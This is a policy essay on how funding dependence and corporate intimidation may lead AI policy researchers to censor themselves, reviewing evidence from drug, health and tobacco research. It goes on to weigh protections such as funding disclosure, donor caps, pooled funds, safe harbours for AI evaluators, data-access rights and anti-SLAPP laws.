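### Comparing researchers with their earlier selves

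A better test of influence would follow the same researchers before and after they get a grant. Suppose analysts favour export controls in 60 percent of their papers before taking money from a chipmaker and 40 percent afterwards. Over the same period, analysts who take no such money go from 60 to 50 percent, perhaps because new evidence has come out. Support fell by 20 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the grants might explain the extra 10.

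This removes permanent differences between people, such as their politics, but not all selection. An analyst may apply for the chipmaker's grant because she has just changed her mind about controls. An investigator could address this by comparing people who won a grant with those who narrowly missed it, or by looking for a sudden change in funding that researchers didn't choose.

Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, found a sudden change of that kind, although the pressure came from a government. In early 2025, news organisations published lists of words that American agencies were using to flag research for scrutiny, such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". Rohner and colleagues collected 28,081 economics working papers, which economists post before journal review and therefore soon after writing them. They compared economists at universities that depend heavily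 on federal money with those at universities that depend on it less.

After the lists appeared, the share of papers that used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the dependent universities. The difference was a similar 2.7 points when Rohner and colleagues compared authors with their own earlier work and classified them by where their whole team worked. When they classified authors only by their own university, the difference was 1.2 points and no longer statistically significant, so the result depends partly on how one treats co-authors.

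About half of the decline came from papers whose main question was about one of these subjects, so economists weren't only changing their wording. The decline also appeared in papers that didn't acknowledge federal funding. This suggests that some economists were avoiding trouble for themselves or their universities, rather than just losing grants for the work.

The study is good evidence that dependence on a funder can change what researchers write about, even in a profession where many have tenure. It is weaker evidence about companies, which can't cancel grants across a whole country, and it didn't test whether the economists' conclusions changed.

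### What this means for AI policy research

It is reasonable to expect some sponsorship bias in AI policy research, because funders there have similar reasons to prefer some findings to others. Its size is much harder to guess. The bias could be larger than in drug research, because policy analysts have more freedom in choosing their questions and comparisons and rarely register a study in advance. But it could also be smaller, since large think tanks have many donors, some of whom want opposite things.

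A sponsor's effect on think-tank papers would be difficult to measure. Most reports of clinical trials name their funder, so investigators can sort the trials by who paid for them. They often couldn't tell which think-tank papers to count as sponsored, because some gifts are not tied to a particular paper and some donors are unnamed.

There may also be too few papers to detect a bias. Suppose that half of independent papers on chip controls favour a chipmaker's position and that sponsored papers are 1.27 times as likely to do so, the same ratio as in the drug studies. By the standard formula, an investigator would need about 210 papers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even a careful study of such a small field could therefore miss a bias of that size.

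Readers can still adjust how much weight they give a single paper. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that independent analysts report failure in 80 percent of cases where controls have failed and 20 percent of cases where they haven't. A report of failure from them is then four times as likely if the controls have failed as if they haven't. If the figures for analysts with Nvidia's money are 90 and 40 percent, the same report from them is only 2.25 times as likely, so it is weaker evidence but still worth something. If one of them reports that the controls are working, however, that report is six times as likely if the controls are working as if they have failed (60 percent against 10), which makes it stronger evidence than the same finding from an independent analyst. By the same reasoning, a finding that controls have failed is stronger evidence when it comes from an analyst funded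 by a foundation that favours them.

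## How many researchers censor themselves?

Nobody knows how many AI policy researchers censor themselves, because no one appears to have published a survey on the question. The best figures come from a survey of American health scientists whose grants politicians attacked in 2003. About half of the respondents said they had changed the wording of later grant applications, and about one in six said they had dropped a study. Research on industry pressure describes many cases but has no comparable percentages.

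### The scientists on a congressional list

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October a congressional staff member accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly on sex and drug use. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed the grants and defended them all, and no researcher lost any money.

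For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers about how they had reacted, then surveyed all 162, of whom 82 (51 percent) replied. Half of the respondents had removed "red flag" words, such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from later applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7 percent had reframed their studies, for instance by switching from single people with minority sexual preferences to married heterosexual couples, and 17 percent had dropped a study or chosen not to renew one. Four people had changed careers. Two of them took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one gave up academic research.

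If none of the 80 people who didn't reply had removed any words, the share who did would be 26 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 75 percent. The share who dropped a study could be anywhere from 9 to 58 percent. Kempner's recruiting suggests that both fear and anger affected who took part. Three people declined because they thought someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk.

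Kempner also questioned people two or three years after the event and had no comparison group, so she couldn't establish that the controversy caused the changes. Scientists adapt their applications to what funders want even without a controversy. She tried to exclude such routine changes by counting only those that respondents attributed to the controversy, but they may have misremembered their reasons.

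Most respondents (71 percent) agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, but only 34 percent thought it had reduced their own chances of NIH funding. Kempner attributes this difference to their belief that careful wording would protect them. All but eight had applied to the NIH again, often with vaguer titles that NIH staff had recommended, so the number of applications would have shown little sign of fear.

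The pressure on these scientists was political rather than commercial. Many also needed the NIH because nobody else would pay for studies as large as theirs, whereas a big think tank can often replace one company's donation. So Kempner's percentages can't be used to estimate self-censorship among AI policy researchers. They are more useful as evidence that an attack can change people's work even if it fails and they lose nothing.

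The expected-cost model predicts that junior researchers will be the most cautious, but her results don't clearly support this. Neither tenure nor seniority distinguished the people who censored themselves from those whom the attack emboldened. With only 82 replies, though, she could easily have missed a real difference.

### Pressure from industry

Doctors were writing about commercial pressure a decade earlier. In *The messenger under attack*, Deyo, Psaty and colleagues (1997) described how special-interest groups intimidated researchers, which two of the writers had experienced themselves. In March 1995, Bruce Psaty presented a study of complications from blood-pressure drugs at a small meeting in San Antonio. Deyo later wrote that hostile questions there began a "relentless attack from drug manufacturers".

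Richard Deyo studied back pain. After researchers argued in the early 1990s that most patients didn't need surgery, people with a financial interest in it tried to get Congress to defund the federal agency that supported such research. The attempt failed but left researchers "skittish" about the topic, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why a lot of important research is not being done*. Such an effect is plausible given what happened at the NIH, but nobody seems to have counted how many researchers were affected.

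The broadest collection of cases is a 2024 review by Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues, *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food spaces*. They found 64 articles, blog posts and other sources, published between 2000 and 2021, that described intimidation. Some sources described several kinds.

| Type of intimidation | Sources | Example |
|---|---|---|
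| Public attacks on someone's reputation | 32 | Calling nutrition researchers "food fascists" |
| Legal threats or lawsuits | 14 | A food company's libel suit against a Swiss campaign group |
| Surveillance | 10 | Spies at a campaign group's meetings in private homes |
| Complaints to authorities | 9 | Accusing tobacco campaigners of illegal lobbying |
| Freedom of information requests | 8 | Repeated demands for tobacco researchers' documents |
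| Complaints to the person or employer | 6 | Emails asking a researcher to change her findings |
| Violence or threats of it | 6 | Death threats to campaigners in Nepal |
| Bribery | 3 | Offers of money to stay out of a court case |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | Spyware on the phones of soft-drink-tax campaigners |
| Burglary | 1 | The theft of laptops from anti-smoking groups in Brussels |

These numbers are counts of publications, not people. Complaints to employers are probably more common than the table suggests, because a quiet call to a dean seldom gets into print. The team also defined intimidation broadly, as anything that makes a person feel frightened or threatened, so Nvidia's "doomer" remarks might count. The sources usually identified companies or their allies as the people behind the public attacks, but not who was behind the worst acts, which were violence, bribery, cyberattacks and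 burglary.

Some targets withdrew. Co-authors took their names off papers because they feared a lawsuit, and one person gave up a tobacco topic after abuse on Twitter. Others switched to safer work, such as helping individual smokers quit instead of campaigning for smoke-free buildings. But the most commonly reported response was to fight back by exposing the intimidation, correcting false claims or going to court. When one researcher learned that a soft-drink company was watching her, she published the times and places of her talks.

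The review can't establish that fighting back is really the most common response, because researchers who expose an attack in the press create a source for the review, while those who quietly drop a subject usually don't.

### What AI policy experts have told interviewers

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems policymakers discuss), 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned academic capture (industry influence over researchers and their work).

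More than half of the experts thought companies influenced academics, but that count doesn't measure how many had held back their own work. An expert can worry about academic capture without having experienced it, or think it works through grants rather than fear. Seventeen people are also too few to represent the field, and the interviews predate the disputes over Nvidia and OpenAI's subpoenas. The lead researcher, Kevin Wei, was a fellow at RAND, which has its own stake in debates about who influences AI policy.

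Later research has collected more incidents. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* includes retaliation against researchers, whistleblowers and lawmakers among the ways AI companies have resisted regulation. Like the tobacco review, it helps identify what companies do but not how many researchers they affect. Steven Adler's conversations about Nvidia have the same limitation.

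Estimates of self-censorship among academics in general depend heavily on what surveys ask. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023) cites a national survey of American faculty in which 25 percent said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. In the same survey, 91 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to do so in publications, meetings, talks or on social media. Between 4 and 11 percent had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research. Much of this concerns controversial opinions and disapproving colleagues, so it provides little evidence about self-censorship caused by companies.

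### Who would answer a survey?

A survey of people who now work on AI policy would miss those who have left. Suppose 100 analysts study chip controls and 20 of them censor themselves because they fear a company. Ten of those 20 then move to other fields. A survey of everyone who remained would find 10 of the 90 censoring themselves, or 11 percent.

Anger or fear could then distort the result further. If 80 percent of the ten remaining self-censors reply because they want to complain, and 40 percent of their colleagues reply, 8 of the 40 respondents will be self-censors. That is 20 percent, which is correct only because two errors cancel out. If the self-censors are frightened and only 20 percent of them reply, they will be 2 of the 34 respondents, or 6 percent.

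Respondents can also mistake ordinary caution for fear. For example, an analyst who cut a paragraph about Nvidia last year because she had only one source may, after reading about the Commerce Department dismissal, remember cutting it out of fear. Her editor might be able to correct her, but no one could detect the error from her questionnaire answers alone.

### Do attacks make people speak up?

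Some people do become more outspoken. In Kempner's survey, 10 percent felt pride when they learned they were on the list, and another 37 percent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several called it a "badge of honor". But even those who said the attack had strengthened their commitment censored themselves. A scientist could denounce the list to her colleagues and still delete the word "homosexual" from her next application.

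Tobacco researchers have described similar defiance. In *They try to suppress us, but we should be louder*, Matthes, Alebshehy and Gilmore (2023) interviewed 29 researchers and campaigners from around the world about media attacks, legal threats and death threats. People who agree to discuss intimidation with anti-smoking researchers are probably more determined than those who quit, so the interviews are better evidence that some people are defiant than that most are.

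AI companies have also faced open criticism. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that suit it, and racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

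In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Adler said under his own name that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". He evidently felt able to express that opinion publicly. In the same article, Anthropic told Fortune that it had tried to make AI companies compete on safety and remained "true to our vision".

Many of the prominent signatories were secure enough in their careers to sign. The statement's website names 92 of them, and 44 describe themselves as professors. Eleven of those are emeritus, and only two are assistant professors, who normally don't have tenure yet. Most of the others founded or run an organisation, and a few have their own AI businesses. None of the 92 lists a post at RAND, CSET, METR or Apollo Research. The organisers presumably displayed their best-known supporters, so the other 900 or so may include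 many junior analysts. Think-tank staff and evaluators may also have stayed away because their employers discourage petitions or because they disagreed with the statement. METR, for example, thought the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's current models was low.

Some signatories did have something to lose. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donations from Anthropic's employees could influence which safety groups thrive, though it concedes that the employees' views vary and that some may fund the company's critics. The heads of several safety nonprofits signed anyway, as did Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a year after OpenAI subpoenaed him.

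Signing is also less risky than publishing alone. A company willing to retaliate against five people could target a quarter of the signers of a 20-person letter, but only 0.5 percent of 1,000 signers. Signing takes a minute and requires no data from the company. An analyst could sign the statement and still decide against spending six months on a paper that her employer's donors would dislike.

### A survey that could measure self-censorship

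A university team with no money from AI companies or their main philanthropic critics could survey everyone who has published or testified on AI policy since 2022, using old staff pages and hearing records to find people who have since left. It should ask those who don't respond to answer just one question, to see whether they differ from the people who completed the survey.

The first questions should be about recent actions rather than feelings. The team could ask whether a respondent had dropped, delayed or softened any work in the past year, and why. The possible reasons should include weak evidence, lack of time and an editor's advice, as well as fear of a company, a foundation or the government, since someone who studies chips may worry more about the White House than about Nvidia.

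*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* measured self-censorship separately for ten controversial claims, and found that more conservative professors self-censored more on all ten. A survey on AI policy could likewise present specific claims, such as "export controls have failed" and "Nvidia should have noticed the smuggling", and ask respondents how confident they are in each and whether they would publish it under their own name. Those who are confident in a claim but unwilling to publish it are more likely to be censoring themselves than those who are unsure of it.

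An experiment would help to isolate the effect of money. Each respondent would read about the same imaginary paper criticising a chipmaker, but a random half would be told that the chipmaker was a donor to their employer. Suppose 400 people took part, and 70 percent said they would publish if the company wasn't a donor, but only 55 percent if it was. The difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. However, people may be more willing to say they would publish an imaginary paper than to publish a real one.

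Confidentiality is harder to protect in such a small field. One common method gives half the respondents four harmless statements and asks only how many are true of them. The other half get the same four plus "I dropped a paper because I feared a company". If the two groups average 1.9 and 2.1, about 20 percent have dropped a paper for that reason, and nobody can tell who. But with 400 people and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, compared with 4 for a direct question. The team would probably do better to ask directly, keep no names and avoid publishing detailed breakdowns, which could identify someone who is, for example, the only junior fellow in Washington studying chip smuggling.

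The team could also compare first drafts from a few dozen volunteers with the published versions. If a draft named a company and the published version did not, the researcher and her editor could separately explain why.

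## What would protect independent research?

Researchers have a few tested protections against funders and a growing number of written promises about access to AI models. They have much less protection when a company calls their employer to complain, which is the kind of pressure people most often allege against Nvidia.

### Publishing who pays

The cheapest measure is for a think tank to publish who funds it, how much they give and for which projects. Readers can then take donors' interests into account, and a donor who pressures an analyst is more likely to be exposed. The US House of Representatives already makes outside witnesses disclose federal and foreign-government money related to the subject of a hearing. The House could also require them to disclose company donations, at almost no cost. Under the current rule, an analyst can testify on chip exports without mentioning that a chipmaker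 gives money to her employer.

The main objection, which the Supreme Court accepted in the Bonta case, is that disclosure deters donors. Exempting small gifts would answer most of this objection, but the threshold should depend on the recipient's income. A $10,000 donation is trivial to Brookings, but it would have been more than 13 percent of The Midas Project's income in the year before OpenAI subpoenaed the group.

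Many people don't comply with disclosure rules, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in social media research. Disclosure can also fail when everybody complies. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they got advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for too little of the bias, so disclosure made their guesses worse. The effect may be weaker for a think tank, which has a reputation to protect.

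Disclosure also does little for the analyst, because a donor whose name is on the website can still complain about her.

### Limiting any one donor's power

A cap limits how much of the budget one funder can provide. If a think tank has other income of O and a cap of c (as a fraction of the budget), the most it can accept from a single funder is

c × O / (1 − c)

With $8 million from other sources and a 20 percent cap, that comes to 0.2 × 8 / 0.8 = $2 million.

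The 5 percent cap at interface, a Berlin think tank, covers only companies, so it didn't stop one foundation from supplying 38 percent of the think tank's income. A cap on every funder would have prevented that, but it would also have prevented Coefficient Giving from launching CSET on anything like the scale it did, since hardly anyone else was paying. To avoid this, a new centre could have five years to get below the limit. The cap should also treat related donors as one. Otherwise, a company, its chairman and his foundation could each give the maximum.

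A gift agreement can stop a donor from choosing staff, approving findings or seeing drafts early. It can also commit the donor to several years of payments whatever the institution concludes. If the $1 million donor in the earlier example had signed for three years and fallen out with the think tank after one, the think tank would still have been owed $2 million, and the director would have had two years to find another donor.

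These agreements work better if outsiders can read them. In 2018, after students went to court over its donor agreements, George Mason University in Virginia released some that gave donors, including the Charles Koch Foundation, a say in choosing or assessing professors. Its president admitted that they fell short of proper academic independence. Donors may object that they should be free to stop paying for bad work, and an agreement can let them withdraw over fraud or missed deadlines. But no agreement can make a donor renew, so an analyst may still worry about losing funding in the final year.

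### A fund that both sides pay into

A pooled fund weakens the link between a donor and any particular researcher. The best-known example is the Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit that studies air pollution. HEI says that car-industry leaders and the US Environmental Protection Agency started it in 1980. On its *HEI Sponsors* page, it describes the money from the two sides as typically "balanced".

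Sponsors can tell the Health Effects Institute (HEI) what they would like to know. HEI consulted them, along with other officials, companies and nonprofits, on its plan for 2025 to 2030 (Health Effects Institute, 2025). A committee of scientists then picks the studies. A second committee, which has no part in picking them, reviews the results and publishes its comments alongside them.

HEI's hardest test came in the late 1990s. A Harvard study had linked fine particles in the air of six American cities to earlier deaths, and the EPA used it to justify stricter limits. Industry groups demanded the raw data, which included confidential health records. Harvard instead gave access to a team HEI had chosen, which reported much the same link in 2000.

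Each side has had reason to dislike HEI's work on diesel exhaust. In 1999 one of its panels judged studies of railway workers too weak to calculate the risk of lung cancer. In 2015 another panel judged newer studies of lorry drivers and miners good enough for that purpose. The change probably reflects better data, and an institute controlled by industry seems unlikely to have made it.

HEI has since applied the model to oil and gas. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton alongside the EPA and a private foundation, and says that none of them selects or reviews the research. But a joint fund depends on all its sponsors, and in July 2025 the EPA announced that it was closing its Office of Research and Development, which is on HEI's list of sponsors.

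Nvidia, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could pay for a similar institute to estimate how many chips smugglers move or how fast Chinese computing power is growing. It would be less suited to settling whether the United States should sell the H200 to China, which depends on how people weigh commercial gains against military risks. The companies might also refuse to join. Carmakers in 1980 could expect the EPA to regulate them whatever they did, but Nvidia may have less reason to cooperate because it has seen the government reverse a chip ban within three months.

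### A compulsory levy

Italy's medicines agency has run a programme of independent drug research since 2005. *Italian program for independent research on drugs* explains that every drug company operating in the country must contribute 5 percent of its yearly spending on promotion. The agency spends the money on research that companies have little commercial reason to fund, and the companies don't control the studies.

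The programme supported 282 studies between 2005 and 2018, according to *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)*. In its first three years it approved 64 rare disease projects for a total of €13.7 million, or about €214,000 each. Of the 62 studies in a follow-up ten years later, researchers had published 39 (63 percent), and the median time to publication was 74 months. Rare disease trials are slow because patients are hard to find, so a policy paper wouldn't take six years. But even a year would be too long for many decisions on chips. The follow-up also doesn't show whether research funded by the levy was less biased than company-funded research would have been.

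*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, a study of advertising rules in Britain and Sweden, calls the levy an "attractive model". It argues that stricter policing of advertisements can't correct bias in how companies design and publish their trials.

A very small levy on AI companies could help fund independent research. Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $130 billion, so a levy of 0.01 percent would have raised about $13 million, more than Coefficient gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy over two years. Nvidia couldn't withhold the money over a paper it disliked, though it could ask Congress to abolish the levy.

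American companies might also object in court. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't make a mushroom producer pay for a joint advertising campaign it disagreed with. A levy that went straight to think tanks might fail for the same reason, while a tax that paid for a public research agency would be safer. But a hostile administration could cancel the agency's grants, as happened at the National Science Foundation. The fund would need a board whose members serve long terms, so that one president couldn't replace them all.

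### Refusing company money

Some institutions take no money from the companies they study. This gives them a clear answer to anyone who suspects bias, but it can leave them dependent on fewer donors. If a think tank with a $20 million budget gets $3 million from ten companies and $6 million from one foundation, giving up the company money without replacing it raises the foundation's share from 30 percent to about 35 percent. The think tank then depends more on the foundation and has lost ten donors who may disagree with one another.

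It also has 15 percent less to spend, and may lose some conversations with engineers who know how the chips work. METR's example shows that an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still see its internal documents, but few institutions are as useful to companies as METR. Refusal makes most sense for a small centre that mainly studies one company. A large think tank with many donors probably gains more from not using a company's money for projects about that company.

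### Safe harbours for people who test AI models

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two promises that AI companies could make to researchers. Their own experience was one reason for the proposal. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, but they withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They admitted that their evidence left out researchers who had been too worried to start.

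In the first promise, a company would agree not to sue people who test its models in good faith, including under laws against computer hacking and bypassing copy protection. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Under the second promise, which is technical, the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Without this promise, a researcher could be safe from a lawsuit and still lose the account she needs for her work.

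Both promises depend on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for some security research, but they reserved "sole discretion" to decide this themselves. Such a promise gives little protection to a researcher whose findings might embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues wanted universities or other outsiders to approve researchers in advance, or an independent body to review suspensions.

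One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal promise covers only people who can later show that they followed the rules, so a criminal gains nothing from it. That answer is weaker for the technical promise, because a company must decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do. Approving researchers in advance helps, but it takes staff time, and a company could approve a few friendly universities and leave out its critics.

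OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although its limits remained unclear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later backed the idea and noted that the open letter supporting it had more than 350 signatures. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws, published a standard safe harbour. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if someone else does (HackerOne, 2026). The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls.

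Adoption of HackerOne's framework is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside testing. In its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the flaws they find but asks them to coordinate the timing.

Reward programmes cover less than Longpre and colleagues wanted. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of safety problems, such as hidden text that makes an AI agent leak its user's data. Except in occasional private programmes, it excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Free credits don't solve the problem either. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) noted that researchers who received free credits from OpenAI or Anthropic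 still had to follow the standard usage policies.

### Promises that a regulator can check

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains a stronger commitment. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

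The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and neither Meta nor Nvidia is on the list. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Nobody appears to have tested the promise in a public dispute yet.

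The promise is also limited to people who test the most advanced models, and each company sets its own criteria for which evaluators get free access. It does nothing for a policy analyst who has never tested a model, and "legal or technical" retaliation doesn't seem to include a complaint to her employer.

Companies can also go back on voluntary commitments. In July 2026, Axios reported a Future of Life Institute finding that the largest AI companies had weakened some of their safety pledges (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). A contract is harder to abandon than a voluntary pledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that companies put non-retaliation commitments into contracts without waiting for a law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators who work inside a company negotiate legal protection before they start. Evaluators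 could then enforce their rights in court, though they still couldn't make the company invite them back.

A law that requires audits would reduce evaluators' dependence on invitations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an Illinois law that requires large developers to undergo annual outside audits for catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state certify evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them.

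A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can still choose a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the company that pays from the organisation that evaluates it. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a version of this with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Each factory normally hired the firm that audited its pollution. For about half the factories, the economists assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a common pool and checked some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

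This is unusually good evidence because random assignment rules out the possibility that honest auditors happened to get cleaner factories. But measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a company could lose control of an AI model. Few organisations have the skills to make that judgement, so a regulator who assigned evaluators at random would have few to choose from.

### A legal right to data

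The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for social media by giving researchers a right to platforms' data. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes under Article 40. Researchers can ask a platform for public data, or ask a national regulator to approve access to internal data, such as records of what users saw. The rules cover services with at least 45 million users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them.

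The regulator, rather than the platform, decides who qualifies for access to internal data. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. They must also protect personal data, explain why they need the data they request and study a systemic risk, such as a threat to elections.

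The early results are poor. Researchers had filed almost 50 requests for internal data by May 2026, about seven months after the process opened, and none had obtained access (Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quoting a Commission official). The official said the process was improving. On the older route to public data, the Weizenbaum Institute found inconsistent application forms, requests stalled by platforms, and poor data.

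One team applied for TikTok data on the first day, 28 October 2025. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of the seven conditions, partly because the team hadn't explained enough about its independence from commercial interests (DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026)). Some of this strictness is sensible, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic's app. But a small nonprofit may give up if it can't afford staff to fill in the forms, as a large university can.

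A similar right could help people who study how the public uses chatbots. It wouldn't help much with chip smuggling, because the most useful records belong to chipmakers, distributors and customs agencies. An equivalent for export controls would be a secure room in which approved researchers could study licensing and shipment records but publish only totals. Companies would fear leaks of their customers' names, so the government would have to check everything that left the room.

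### Public computing power

Researchers who run large tests could also use computers that no AI company controls. Britain spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. Once a government has bought the chips, Nvidia can't easily deny them to a researcher it dislikes.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve African projects that evaluated AI. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, data or money behind them were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from how Adan and colleagues defined independence, and twelve projects is a small sample. They counted philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control while they lasted, but company credits as only partly so, because the provider may be able to withdraw them.

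Public computers also can't run a company's closed model unless the company provides it. Most policy researchers don't need a supercomputer. Someone who estimates smuggling from court cases and resale listings would benefit more from a research assistant than from more computing power.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Under California's anti-SLAPP law, which Judge Breyer used against X, the defendant must first show that the claim targets speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a realistic chance of winning, or the judge dismisses the claim and normally makes the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal costs.

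The EU adopted its own anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024. It covers abusive civil cases with a cross-border element and lets courts dismiss unfounded ones early, according to the International Press Institute. Courts can also penalise the plaintiff and must refuse to enforce abusive judgments from outside the EU, according to eucrim's *Anti-SLAPP Directive Published*. That last rule could protect a European researcher's savings if an American company won such a case in a US court.

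Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the anti-SLAPP directive into national law. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) found that only seven of the 26 countries bound by the directive had final measures on that day. Hungary didn't appear to have started. In July the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands (EAPIL, *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition*, 2026).

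Even a country that copies the directive may leave gaps. Germany was still debating whether to protect people in purely domestic cases. Borg-Barthet and Farrington, in *The EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive*, urge governments to treat it as a foundation for stronger laws. The directive might not have saved AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project either, because a claim that the group had broken the platform's rules could have been strong enough to avoid early dismissal.

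Anti-SLAPP laws also generally protect people a company has sued, not outsiders it has subpoenaed, such as Encode and The Midas Project. A better protection would require a litigant to get a judge's permission before demanding an outsider's donor list, unpublished research or messages about legislation, and to pay reasonable costs in advance. Many American states already give journalists' notes special protection. This rule would slow litigants with good reasons for asking, including a company whose rival was paying its critics, but a judge could quickly approve a narrow question about payments from the rival.

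Legal defence funds help in the meantime. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, founded in 2011, gives free legal help to climate scientists who face demands for their emails or attacks on their work. An AI policy fund could work like insurance. Suppose 200 small groups each have a 2 percent chance a year of a $50,000 legal bill. Their expected bills total $200,000 a year, or $1,000 per group. But the bills may arrive together. If a company subpoenaed seven members at once, as OpenAI did with its critics, the fund would owe $350,000, so it would need reserves. Its donors would matter too, because money from Musk would have confirmed OpenAI's suspicions.

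### What employers can promise

A university could promise in its contracts to defend staff whom a company sues or subpoenas over honest research, with a lawyer who represents the researcher rather than the university. Fischer had to hire his own lawyer. Universities will object that they can't promise to defend work they haven't examined, because it might be fraudulent. An outside panel could quickly decide whether the research was honest, ideally within the 14 days that a recipient normally has to object to a federal subpoena.

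Contracts should also protect researchers' right to publish. After the Olivieri affair, the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals agreed in 2001 to stop sponsors from suppressing information about risks to patients. In AI research, a fair clause would give a company 30 days to correct errors and remove trade secrets or personal data. It would also let the researcher disclose how much the company had removed, as METR could with Anthropic. A company could stretch the definition of a trade secret to cover awkward evidence, but a neutral expert who had signed a confidentiality agreement could settle such disputes. A company that gave up its right to review the results altogether would gain readers' trust.

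Think tanks could keep a log of what donors and companies say about their work. Staff would note who called, which paper they complained about and what they asked for, and the think tank would publish a summary each year. The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, has a similar rule for many of its pending decisions. Anyone who lobbies its officials privately about them must put a summary on the public record. The commission tightened the rule in 2011 because many of the summaries contained too little information.

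A log would take a few hours of staff time a month. It would also protect companies. If Nvidia had called only to correct a chip specification, for example, the record would help disprove a rumour that it had called for another reason. Donors could avoid the log by talking to a trustee privately, so trustees would have to report those conversations too. An opponent in a lawsuit might demand the log, which is another reason to limit subpoenas.

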